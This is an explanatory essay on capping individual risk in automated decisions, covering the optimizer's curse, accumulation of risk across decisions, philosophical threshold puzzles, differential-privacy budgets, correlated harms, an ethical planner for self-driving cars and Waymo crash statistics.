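A system that chooses options by its own risk estimates tends to choose those whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose a delivery system can choose between ten routes past a house. Each would give the resident a risk of 12 in 100,000, and the cap is 10 in 100,000. The system's estimates are right on average, but each is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low, independently of the others. Unless all ten are too high, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, at least one route has an estimate of 9. The system then chooses such a route, records that it meets the cap and exposes the resident to a risk of 12 in 100,000.

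*Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with introducing this effect as the "optimizer's curse". A system that only minimized the total would also underestimate the risk here, but its choice would do no harm because the routes are equally dangerous. Under a cap, the error causes the system to accept an option it should have rejected.

A model that is accurate for nearly all past decisions can still be badly wrong in the small region where the optimizer finds its best option, so an accurate model is not enough protection. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) demonstrate this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities and arranged the data so that no policy could produce more employment than random assignment. The standard method, which uses a model to predict a policy's results, still reported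 gains of around 60%. Training a second model on separate data does not solve the problem if both models have the same bias. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that Bastani and colleagues examined in *Management Science*, 53 used the standard method to evaluate their policies.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied the equivalent problem for limits. Their systems learned a limit from data, such as the minimum pressure in a water network or the minimum output of a chemical plant, then searched for the cheapest design that met it. Depending on the task, between 36.6% and 50.7% of the chosen designs broke the true limit. Adding a safety margin that covered the model's error for about 90% of randomly selected designs barely reduced the violation rate, to between 35.2% and 48.5%.

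In a further test, such a margin covered as few as 17% of the designs the optimizer chose. It nearly always covered a larger share of designs that were just as close to the limit but that the optimizer had not chosen. Most of the failure therefore came from the optimizer's selection, not simply from the designs being close to the limit.

### Testing the options that the system chooses

Thind and colleagues' remedy is to test the margin on the designs the optimizer chooses. They fix a margin, let the optimizer solve 300 new problems, and check each chosen design in a simulator. They accept the margin only if no more than 19 designs break the limit. This threshold gives 95% confidence that every accepted margin in the study has a violation rate of at most 12%. In later tests of 22 accepted margins, the highest violation rate was 5%. Eight rejected margins had rates between 13% and 20%. Choosing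 and testing one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The guarantee no longer holds if the solver or the mix of problems changes.

A cap on individual risk is harder to test, because a simulator can't provide a pedestrian's true probability of injury. The operator can instead count real injuries among people whose estimated risk is just under the cap. If there are none in 30,000 person-years, the operator can be 95% confident that the group's average risk is below 10 in 100,000 per year. If there is one injury, the same conclusion requires about 47,000 person-years. This still tests an average, but it covers the people for whom an underestimate matters most.

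A randomized trial can test a policy before the system adopts it. The evaluator uses only the cases in which the trial made the same decision the new policy would have made, so it can use observed outcomes without a model to predict them. Bastani and colleagues call this the gold standard, but note that the results can be very imprecise when there are many possible decisions, because few cases match.

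Safety margins also reduce performance, so a designer who sets one is deciding how much benefit to give up. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) tests a method that has to estimate part of its safety constraint. The method consistently kept violations below the chosen rate, but returned to standard care in some steps. Allowing more violations let it use standard care less often and achieve better results.

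A safety margin has to cover the kind of error that actually occurs. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) reports simulations of a planner that steers around an obstacle. With noisy information about distances, the planner became too cautious and stopped short of its goal. With exact distances but an 80% error in its internal model of speed, it planned a safe path and then clipped the obstacle. A wider margin for distance errors would not have addressed the cause of the collision, but comparing the planned path with the actual one would have revealed the fault.

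## Adding up risks across decisions and systems

Even with a perfect estimate of someone's risk, a designer still has to decide what the cap covers. It could cover a single decision, everything one company's system does in a year, or all the risks a person faces over a lifetime. A cap on each manoeuvre suits a self-driving car, because the car can check it on the spot, but a pedestrian's risk builds up over many manoeuvres by many cars.

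Suppose every delivery vehicle keeps a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at or below one in a million each time it passes. If each pass carries a risk *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one injury in *n* passes is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

which is close to *n* × *q* as long as that product is small. The table gives the result for three pedestrians when every pass is exactly at the cap.

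| Pedestrian | Passes a year | Risk in a year | Risk in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets one vehicle a week | 52 | 0.005% | 0.26% |
| Meets five a day | 1,825 | 0.18% | 8.7% |
| Courier on foot in a busy district | 10,000 | 1% | 39% |

Every vehicle obeys the cap per pass, but only the first pedestrian would be within a yearly cap of 10 in 100,000. Protecting the courier to that standard would require a cap of one in 100 million per pass, which would needlessly slow vehicles near people who rarely encounter them. Identical software can make the build-up of risk worse, because vehicles looking for the shortest route all choose the same street.

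### Two permitted acts and a forbidden pair

Philosophers encountered this problem when they asked how an absolute prohibition, such as never killing an innocent person, applies under uncertainty. Forbidding every act that risks violating the prohibition would rule out driving a friend to the airport, while forbidding only acts that are certain to violate it would rule out almost nothing. The obvious compromise is to permit an act if its probability of violating the prohibition is below some threshold.

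*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) argues against such thresholds with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You may shoot a skier who means to kill, but never an innocent one who is doing it unwittingly. Suppose the threshold is 5% and each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule then permits shooting either skier when each is considered alone. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

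Judging each shot separately seems to remove the conflict only if the marksman uses two bullets. A good enough marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet, and that single act would carry the whole 7.84% risk, yet the number of bullets hardly seems to make a moral difference.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold should apply to each person's risk if the prohibition rests on what that person is entitled to object to. Each skier has a 4% chance of being an innocent victim whether you shoot one or both, so you may shoot both. A cap on individual risk already works this way. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports that the conflict returns when several acts endanger the same person, as in the courier's case. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*,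 also objects that such a rule, like any hard cap, favors putting many people just under the threshold over putting one person just above it.

A designer can answer the objection about repeated risks by adding up each person's risk over a period and comparing the sum with the cap. The objection about many people who each face a risk just under the threshold requires a rule about their total risk. In Huemer's example of criminal trials, courts convict 1,000 people who each have a 4% chance of being innocent. Every conviction is within a 5% threshold, but the courts should expect to punish 40 innocent people.

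Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, defends judging each choice separately. On this view, the risk threshold applies to each act, not to pairs of acts, so a pair is permissible if both acts are. Tarsney treats the marksman with one bullet as making two choices, since the marksman controls each skier's fate independently. If the marksman could only kill both skiers or neither, there would be just one choice, and the rule would forbid shooting. Whether the marksman may shoot both skiers with one bullet therefore depends on whether they could have been shot separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

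This defence is of little use to the designer of an AI system. A designer who installs one policy in a whole fleet decides thousands of passes at once, much like the marksman whose only shot kills both skiers or neither. And the courier's chance of injury is 1% a year no matter how many choices we say the designer made.

Another reply replaces the threshold with weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes theories that count a wrongful killing as a fixed harm of, say, 1,000 and cap the total value of lives saved at, say, 100. Killing someone who is certainly innocent is then never worthwhile, but a small risk of doing so can be. Suppose each life saved counts as 1 until the cap is reached, and each skier has a 0.5% chance of being innocent. Shooting one skier to save 10 people has an expected harm of 5 and a benefit of 10. Shooting one skier in each of 30 such cases has a total expected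 harm of 150 and a benefit of only 100, because of the cap. So this theory also permits each act and forbids the combination, though only at a larger scale.

### Ignoring very small risks

A designer could avoid much of this accounting by ignoring any risk below a cutoff of, say, one in a million. Wikman-Svahn, one of the philosophers who proposed the soft cap, gave three objections to exempting very small radiation doses from regulation regardless of how many people receive them.

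- Small risks to one person add up. A thousand exempt sources that each add one in a million give that person a risk of about one in 1,000.
- Small risks to many people can add up to a large expected harm, as with Adler's chemical in drinking water.
- Small risks to many people can make it likely that several will be harmed. If 10 million people each face an independent risk of one in a million, there is a 97% chance that at least five will die.

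Wikman-Svahn later suggested deciding exemptions case by case and granting them only if the expected harm stays small. This answers the second objection and largely answers the third, because five deaths cannot be likely if the expected number is far below one. It doesn't answer the first, because a thousand sources could each meet this condition and still expose the same person.

Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that cutoffs also make decisions depend on how someone describes the risks. A system might count a route's risk of killing a pedestrian if it lists that risk as one entry of 3 in a million, but ignore it if it lists the route's four streets separately, because each street's risk of 0.75 in a million falls below the cutoff.

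### A working account for each person

Capping accumulated risk requires keeping a running total of it, as privacy engineers already do with differential privacy. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much the published results of an analysis can depend on any one person's data. The analyst adds random noise so that an outsider can learn little from the results about whether a given person's data was included.

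In the simplest version, an analysis *A* has a privacy loss of at most ε if, for every data set *S*, every person *i* and every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[A(S) is in E] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(S without i) is in E],

and the same holds with the two data sets exchanged. Here exp(ε) is the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. Suppose an insurer would have a 1% chance of raising your premium after reading results that left you out. If the results include you, that chance is at most about 1.1% when ε is 0.1, and 2.7% when ε is 1.

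Losses add up over analyses because the ratios multiply: exp(ε₁) × exp(ε₂) = exp(ε₁ + ε₂). Ten analyses with a loss of 0.1 each have a combined loss of at most 1. A company can therefore set a privacy budget and stop running analyses when the total loss reaches it.

The usual method assigns everyone the same privacy loss, based on the largest effect that any possible person could have on the analysis. In *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, Feldman and Zrnic (2020) instead base each person's privacy loss on the effect of their own data. Someone whose income is close to the neighbourhood's average hardly changes the average, so that person loses little privacy when the analyst publishes it.

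1. Before each analysis, calculate the largest effect that each person's data could have on the result.
2. Add this to the person's earlier losses. If the sum would exceed the budget, leave that person's data out.
3. Run the analysis on everyone who remains, and charge each of them.

Simple addition is harder to justify when the analyst chooses each analysis after seeing earlier results, because a person's future losses then depend partly on random noise. Feldman and Zrnic proved that addition is still valid in this case for Rényi differential privacy, a related measure of privacy loss that can be converted into ε.

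Suppose an app publishes a daily count of the users who took part in some activity, with enough noise that the budget covers ten counts. Under the usual method, the company must stop after ten days, but with individual accounts it can continue. A user who takes part on only three days stays in the data throughout, while one who takes part every day drops out after the tenth.

### What the budget costs

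A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but less accurate results, as *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (2026) notes. Feldman and Zrnic measured this loss of accuracy by training a neural network to recognize handwritten digits. They also tried a poor setting that let each image influence a training step too much, which left fewer steps within the privacy budget. The table gives the average share of digits the network recognized.

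| ε | Good settings, usual accounting | Good settings, individual accounts | Poor settings, usual accounting | Poor settings, individual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 84.5% | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 94.9% | 92.1% | 94.3% |
| 1.0 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 95.3% |

With good settings, cutting the budget from 1.0 to 0.3 lowered accuracy by three percentage points. Individual accounts recovered at most 0.3 points, less than the variation between runs at that budget. They helped much more with poor settings, which are more common when an analyst cannot tune everything in advance.

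Leaving people out can also distort the results. The app's daily count stays accurate for the users still in the data, but it excludes more and more of the most active ones. *From One Query to Many* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI systems that look up documents to answer questions. One such system, MURAG, gives each document a budget and retires it when the budget runs out, so the most-used documents drop out first.

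### Why physical risk has no shared account

A person's private information can leak through many companies at once, so a separate budget for each company has the same weakness as a cap on each delivery firm. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in a planned web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. The user's browser stores the advertisements it has shown. Before releasing a report, the browser deducts the privacy loss from a budget. If the budget has run out, it sends an empty report.

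The draft standard relied mainly on a separate budget for each advertiser. Tholoniat and colleagues proved that this can fail even if the advertisers never share data. One advertiser's results can influence which advertisements people see next, which can change the data in another advertiser's measurements. In the worst case, the privacy loss to a single advertiser grows in proportion to the number of advertisers.

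A common budget for all of them solves this, but an attacker with many web domains could use up the budget and block everyone else's measurements. Big Bird therefore adds quotas for sites that show advertisements and sites that sell things, and limits how many quotas one user action can activate. Like dose constraints, the quotas keep one source from using the whole allowance. The draft standard has adopted the method and was in wide review in August 2026.

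The browser can track a user's total privacy loss because every report passes through it. It can calculate the loss from the design of the measurement, and send an empty report if a request would exceed the budget. No single device can track the risk a pedestrian faces from every company's vehicles. The companies would have to estimate each risk with their own models, which may give different estimates for the same person. Once a pedestrian's risk allowance is used up, a vehicle has to wait, slow down or take another street, which may put someone else at risk. To track the total, the companies would also need to recognize the pedestrian at every encounter, which would create a detailed record of where that person goes.

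Keeping a risk account for each street would avoid the need to track individuals. Companies could report to the city the estimated risk of each pass along a street. The city would add up the street's total for the year and give each company a share of the allowance, so that no firm could use all of it to keep its rivals out. This would protect someone who lives on the shortest route, but it would do less for the courier, whose risk comes from many streets that may each be within their limit.

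### Harms that strike together

Even a perfect account of each person's risk would omit whether the harms happen together. Anna and Ben each face a 50% chance of death whether one coin toss decides which of them dies, one toss kills both or neither, or each has a separate toss.

| | Neither dies | Only Anna | Only Ben | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss kills one of them | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
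| One toss kills both or neither | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A separate toss for each | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Anna and Ben each have a 50% risk in every row, and the expected number of deaths is always one. A cap on each person's risk can't distinguish the rows, and neither can the total risk, but people may have good reasons to prefer one row over another. If Anna and Ben are the parents of a young child, they might want to be sure that one of them survives. Others would prefer the toss that gives both the same fate, with a 50% chance that nobody dies.

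Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish ex ante equity from ex post equity. The three rows are equally fair ex ante, since Anna and Ben have the same chances, but only the toss for both or neither guarantees them the same outcome. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, analyses six equity axioms for a two-person society with these four outcomes and identifies which are compatible with one another.

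Ralph Keeney had shown in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. The case of two people with independent risks *p* and *q* shows why. Let one death count as a harm of 1 and two deaths as a harm of *h*. The expected harm is

(p + q − 2pq) × 1 + pq × h = p + q + pq(h − 2).

If the total risk *p* + *q* is fixed, the chance of two deaths, *pq*, is largest when the two risks are equal. Changing the risks from 20% and 0% to 10% each raises the chance of two deaths from 0% to 1%, and the chance of no deaths from 80% to 81%. A planner who looks only at the number of deaths will prefer the equal risks if *h* is less than 2, meaning that two deaths are less than twice as bad as one. A planner who is averse to catastrophes has an *h* above 2, and would rather put the whole risk on one person.

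The conflict is less severe for a planner who considers more than the number of deaths. Such a planner can value equal risks for their own sake, by using a cap or a soft cap, and still count two deaths as more than twice as bad as one. The two aims may favour different options, but a planner can consistently hold both.

Keeney also assumed that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, think this limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes, and they extend the result to linked risks. The toss that kills either Anna or Ben shows how much the link matters, because their risks are equal but they never die together. An employer who draws lots for a dangerous job that needs only one worker also gives the workers equal risks with no chance that two of them die together.

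It is less clear that people are averse to catastrophes at all. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person among *N* with an independent 1/*N* risk of death for each person. In a large group, the independent risks give a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that two or more people do. Most respondents preferred the certain death, which shows an aversion to catastrophe. But Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies from several fields and found more evidence against such an aversion than for it.

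These surveys are a weak basis for giving deaths in a disaster extra weight. The practical consequences are a better reason, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community. However, a planner who uses any extra weight will sometimes accept more expected deaths to avoid a disaster.

### Separate limits on large accidents

Dutch safety policy treats large accidents as a separate problem. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, lists three criteria that Dutch engineers have proposed: a limit on individual risk, a limit on "societal risk", and economically optimal spending on safety. Societal risk is the probability of an accident with many deaths. Analysts plot it as an FN curve, which gives the yearly probability of an accident that kills *N* or more people for each *N*. The regulator draws a line that the curve should stay below.

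For example, a line might limit the yearly probability of an accident with ten or more deaths to one in 100,000, and the probability of an accident with 100 or more to one in 10 million. An accident with ten times as many deaths must then be 100 times less likely, whereas a line that treated all deaths alike would require it to be only ten times less likely.

Dutch policy is inconsistent in how it weighs large accidents. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, the criteria for hazardous industry give extra weight to deaths in large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count each death the same. How strict the limits are also depends on what counts as one source of risk. Two neighbouring plants that each just meet the limit will together produce large accidents twice as often as it allows.

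### One policy in many machines

AI makes linked harms more likely when thousands of machines run the same software. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 vehicles, each with one regular passenger, and faults in their shared software cause one expected death a year. This could happen in two ways.

| | Independent faults | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Each vehicle has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing its passenger | A 1 in 1,000 chance a year that an update kills the passengers of 1,000 random vehicles |
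| Each passenger's yearly risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A cap on individual risk and a count of expected deaths treat the two fleets alike, but the illustrative Dutch-style line distinguishes them because the update's chance of killing 100 or more people is 10,000 times what the line allows. To apply the line this way, the regulator would have to count all the deaths from one update as a single accident, even though the crashes might happen in different cities over several hours.

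The operator can reduce the danger by sending each update to 1% of the fleet first. If it notices the fault before updating the rest, about ten people die instead of 1,000. Testing updates this way lowers both each passenger's risk and the total risk, so an operator that uses either measure already has a reason to do it.

An operator could instead run two independently written programs, each in half the fleet. If each has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a faulty update, a fault kills about 500 people instead of 1,000, but faults happen about twice as often. Each passenger's risk and the expected number of deaths stay the same. An operator that considers only those two numbers would pay nothing for the second program, and would reject it if it were even slightly less safe than the first. The operator would have a safety reason to use both only if there were a separate limit on large accidents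 or extra weight on them.

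## Self-driving vehicles

In 2022 Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich published *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes driving software that limits each road user's risk and scores how the remaining risk is distributed among them. They worried that carmakers would otherwise favour their own passengers, who have an interest in a car that protects them whatever the risk to others. The car repeats four steps throughout a journey.

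1. Sample trajectories. The car generates many paths that it could follow next.
2. Estimate the risks. For each path, it multiplies each road user's probability of a collision by the harm that the collision would do to that person.
3. Sort the paths. It places them in four levels of validity and keeps only those in the highest level that any path reaches. A path that exceeds the "maximum acceptable risk" for someone cannot be in the top level.
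4. Choose. It takes the remaining path with the lowest cost, drives the first part of it and starts again.

To estimate collision probabilities, a neural network predicts where each road user is most likely to go and how uncertain that prediction is. The harm is a number from 0 to 1, based on how often similar collisions in American crash records caused serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. If road users A and B have masses m_A and m_B, the change for A is

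Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × their relative speed.

When a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 32 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The model also includes the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. Age and sex are deliberately excluded, in line with the advice of ethics committees. Old cyclists are more likely than young ones to die in the same collision, so the model will tend to underestimate old cyclists' risk.

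A path lasts several moments, each with its own collision probability. Because these probabilities are linked, the car uses the highest risk along the path instead of adding the probabilities up. Passing close to a cyclist for ten seconds therefore counts the same as doing so for one second if the peak risk is equal.

### How the planner scores risk

The cost of a path includes travel time and comfort as well as risk. The risk part has four terms:

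risk cost = w₁(B − D) + w₂E + w₃M,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are for the designer to set.

- Total risk (*B*) is the average risk of the *n* road users, (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n.
- Equality (*E*) is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- Worst harm (*M*) is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- Responsibility (*D*) is a deduction for people who helped to create the danger. Each person's risk counts for less in proportion to a responsibility score between 0 and 1.

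The equality term can make the planner choose a path that is worse for everyone. In the overtaking example, the middle of the lane gave the cyclist, the car passenger and the lorry driver risks of 25, 20 and 2 per ten million. If another path gave each of them a risk of 30 per ten million, with the same worst harm and no deduction for responsibility, the planner could choose it because the equality term favours equal risks.

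| Path | Average risk | Average difference | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane (25, 20, 2) | 15.7 | 15.3 | 31.0 |
| Equal risks (30, 30, 30) | 30 | 0 | 30.0 |

With equal weights, the planner prefers the second path, although all three people are safer on the first. Raising the lowest risk by one unit adds 1/*n* to the average risk and subtracts 2/*n* from the average difference. The designer can therefore prevent this result by keeping the weight on equality below half the weight on total risk. Any planner that penalizes differences in risk, including the one in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), needs a similar check.

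The worst-harm term also needs careful scaling. A harm of 0.5 is far larger than a risk of a few in ten million, so the term would dominate the score if it were not raised to the power γ. With γ at 17, a harm of 0.5 shrinks to about 1 in 130,000, but a harm of 0.9 shrinks only to about 1 in 6, so the possibility of a very severe collision would still outweigh almost any difference in probability.

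Someone who breaks a traffic rule gets a higher responsibility score, as does the driver behind in a rear-end collision, who was better able to prevent it. People in motor vehicles also get a small score whatever they do, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that the responsibility term will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. They concede that software can't easily tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. A planner that ignores age would also discount the risk to a child who runs after a ball as it would an adult's.

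The published formula also appears to contain a slip. It divides the total risk by *n* but not the deduction for responsibility. With five road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.2 in the average, so a responsibility score of 0.5 would reduce that weight to −0.3. The planner would then gain by putting that person in more danger. According to the paper, the planner must never do this without some benefit, so the deduction should presumably be divided by *n* too.

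### A cap for each manoeuvre

The maximum acceptable risk works like a hard cap as long as some path meets it. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the cap and staying behind them would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. If every path exceeds the cap, the car ignores travel time and comfort and considers only risk. This is a sensible fallback, but unlike a soft cap, the risk cost gives no extra weight to the part of someone's risk above the cap.

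The cap on each person's risk applies to one manoeuvre by one car, so it does not limit the total risk to a cyclist who is overtaken many times in a year. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest starting from the safety of human drivers and expect the public to demand considerably more safety than that, but they want society to choose the cap's value and the weights. They rule out a cap of zero because a car allowed no risk could never move.

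### What the simulations found

The Munich team tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others had been written to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave all its principles equal weight. The comparison also included a selfish planner, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

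Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the analysis focused on the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in cars.

The simulated crashes supported this less clearly. The ethical planner's advantage for vulnerable road users largely disappeared, and harm to them was similar under the selfish planner. The team attributes this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The crashes are still the more independent test, because the first result relies on the same kind of risk estimates the planner uses.

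The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The team left out the responsibility term because a simulated pedestrian cannot learn to be more careful. The risk model covered only uncertainty about where other people would go. It left out pedestrians the sensors miss and errors in controlling the car, which could matter more on a real street.

Tolksdorf and colleagues, whose 2026 simulations found that a car could lower other people's risk by accepting slightly more itself, criticize the Munich planner for assessing risk only from the car's perspective. Their point about uncertainty is fair, because when a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, its planner has already chosen the maneuver but the other driver doesn't know it is coming. Their complaint that the planner also ignores differences in severity is harder to accept, because its harm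 formula treats the cyclist and the car very differently.

Their own planner can minimize the car's risk, the risk to others or the two combined. At a T-junction, the version that minimized only the car's own risk turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two stopped and let it pass. The combined version also merged into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when they could not.

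The version that counted only other people's risk had the highest total risk. It took on much more risk itself without consistently making others much safer than the combined version did. A car designed to keep total risk low therefore has to count its own passengers' risk too. However, the combined score does not cap any one road user's risk.

These results provide little evidence about pedestrians and cyclists. Of the 683 scenarios, 547 took place at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from an American highway. The researchers also set by hand how well others could predict the car, because software that estimates this is still at an early stage.

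### Where people want the car to drive

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked people in Germany how a self-driving car should divide risk in ordinary traffic. Each participant saw one picture of the car between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps. Moving the car closer to one road user made a collision with that person more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position had the lowest overall chance of a collision.

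The survey varied the number of people in the other cars from one to five, replaced one car with a cyclist in some pictures, and sometimes asked participants to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. Of 4,104 people, 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part.

With one person on each side, participants put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. With unequal numbers, they moved it towards the car with fewer people. The regression implies that changing the numbers from one against one to five against one shifted the self-driving car by about 9 of the 99 steps if it was empty, and by about 8 if participants imagined riding in it. Participants who imagined riding in it were therefore willing to raise their own chance of a crash to protect a larger group. Few had misunderstood the risk to the passenger, since 50 of 57 people in a follow-up correctly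 picked the middle as safer for the passenger than a position on the far right.

Moving away from the fuller car reduces expected deaths at the expense of the person on the other side. Suppose the self-driving car is empty and moves a distance *x* away from a car with five people, towards a car with one. If the chance of hitting each car falls exponentially with distance, expected deaths are proportional to

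5e^(−kx) + e^(kx),

where *k* sets how quickly the risks change. The sum is lowest when e^(2kx) = 5. At that point, the lone driver is five times as likely to be hit as each person in the other car. A planner that minimizes expected deaths would go there, and a cap on each person's risk might stop it earlier.

The participants' small shift is consistent with caring about both the number of victims and the lone driver, but also with many people simply leaving the car near the middle. Krügel and Uhl did not ask about a cap, so we cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right.

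Cyclists got slightly more room than a car with one person. The difference could have been chance when the other car also held one person, but it was statistically significant when that car held four or five. Cyclists' greater vulnerability can't explain the difference, since every collision was fatal for everyone. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve extra room because they put other people at less risk.

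The study is reasonable evidence that many people reject pure crash avoidance, but weak evidence for any particular weights. More than half of those invited failed the comprehension questions, and those who passed may think differently from the rest. The risks were also imaginary, so participants faced no danger by accepting them. Earlier studies of unavoidable crashes found that people approve of cars that minimize deaths but would rather ride in cars that protect their passengers.

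### Fewer deaths, different victims

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a self-driving fleet can reduce total deaths and still be unacceptable. They cite an example from Goodall in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants a year but 100 more pedestrians. The fleet saves a net 900 lives a year by moving some of the danger onto people outside the cars.

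Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, regard lower total risk as necessary but not sufficient. They also want manufacturers to avoid moving risk onto vulnerable groups, follow the industry's safety standards and fix particular hazards even when the overall safety record is good. They argue that a computer should not be excused for driving that would be negligent in a human, and that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle anyone to kill one person.

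Whether Goodall's pedestrians have a complaint depends on whether they also ride in cars. Suppose 100 million people share both changes equally. Each person's yearly risk falls by 10 in a million in cars and rises by 1 in a million on foot, so everyone is safer. But someone who never rides in a car gets only the increase. A cap on individual risk would probably allow such a small rise. The objection is that it is unfair for these people to bear an added risk for a benefit that goes to others.

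A rule that no group may become worse off protects groups better than a cap on risk does, but it allows existing risks to continue, however high they are. If pedestrians in one district already face a very high risk, a fleet that leaves that risk unchanged satisfies the rule. Whether a fleet satisfies the rule also depends on how the regulator defines the groups, and with enough small groups, some will look worse off by chance.

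In one of Koopman and Widen's other examples, total deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining deaths happen because cars roll through stop signs. The second fleet may not have increased anyone's risk, but it is objectionable because the manufacturer could prevent the remaining deaths cheaply. This supports a duty like ALARA rather than a cap. For the first fleet, we would also need to check whether children are less safe than before.

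They warn that even the total can mislead, because a new car with automatic emergency braking may have fewer crashes than the average older car although its computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. In one set of data they cite, early users of an automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

### Crashes by type of road user

The best real-world evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table shows some of the main types of crash in which someone was injured.

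| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| With a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 340 | 13 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 139 | 73 | 48% |

Figures through June, over 271 million miles, are similar. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports reductions of 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

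Up to March, injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists fell by a combined 88%. All other injury crashes fell by about 80%, calculated from Waymo's overall crash rates. The fleet therefore seems to have helped people outside cars at least as much as people inside them, and these figures show no sign of the transfer of risk that Koopman and Widen feared.

Waymo's crash counts are small, so chance variation in them leaves a range of about 84% to 97% for the reduction in pedestrian crashes and 70% to 93% for cyclist crashes. Waymo raises the figures for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 55, and the reduction would still be 89%.

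An independent study also found fewer crashes but does not separate types of road user. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The result for all reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

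Crashes per mile may also make a taxi fleet look safer than it is. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no passenger to injure, so it has fewer injury crashes even if its driving is no safer. Empty miles also expose pedestrians to additional risk. If half of Waymo's miles were empty everywhere, and private cars would have made the same trips with no empty miles, the reduction in pedestrian crashes per passenger mile would be about 86% instead of 93%.

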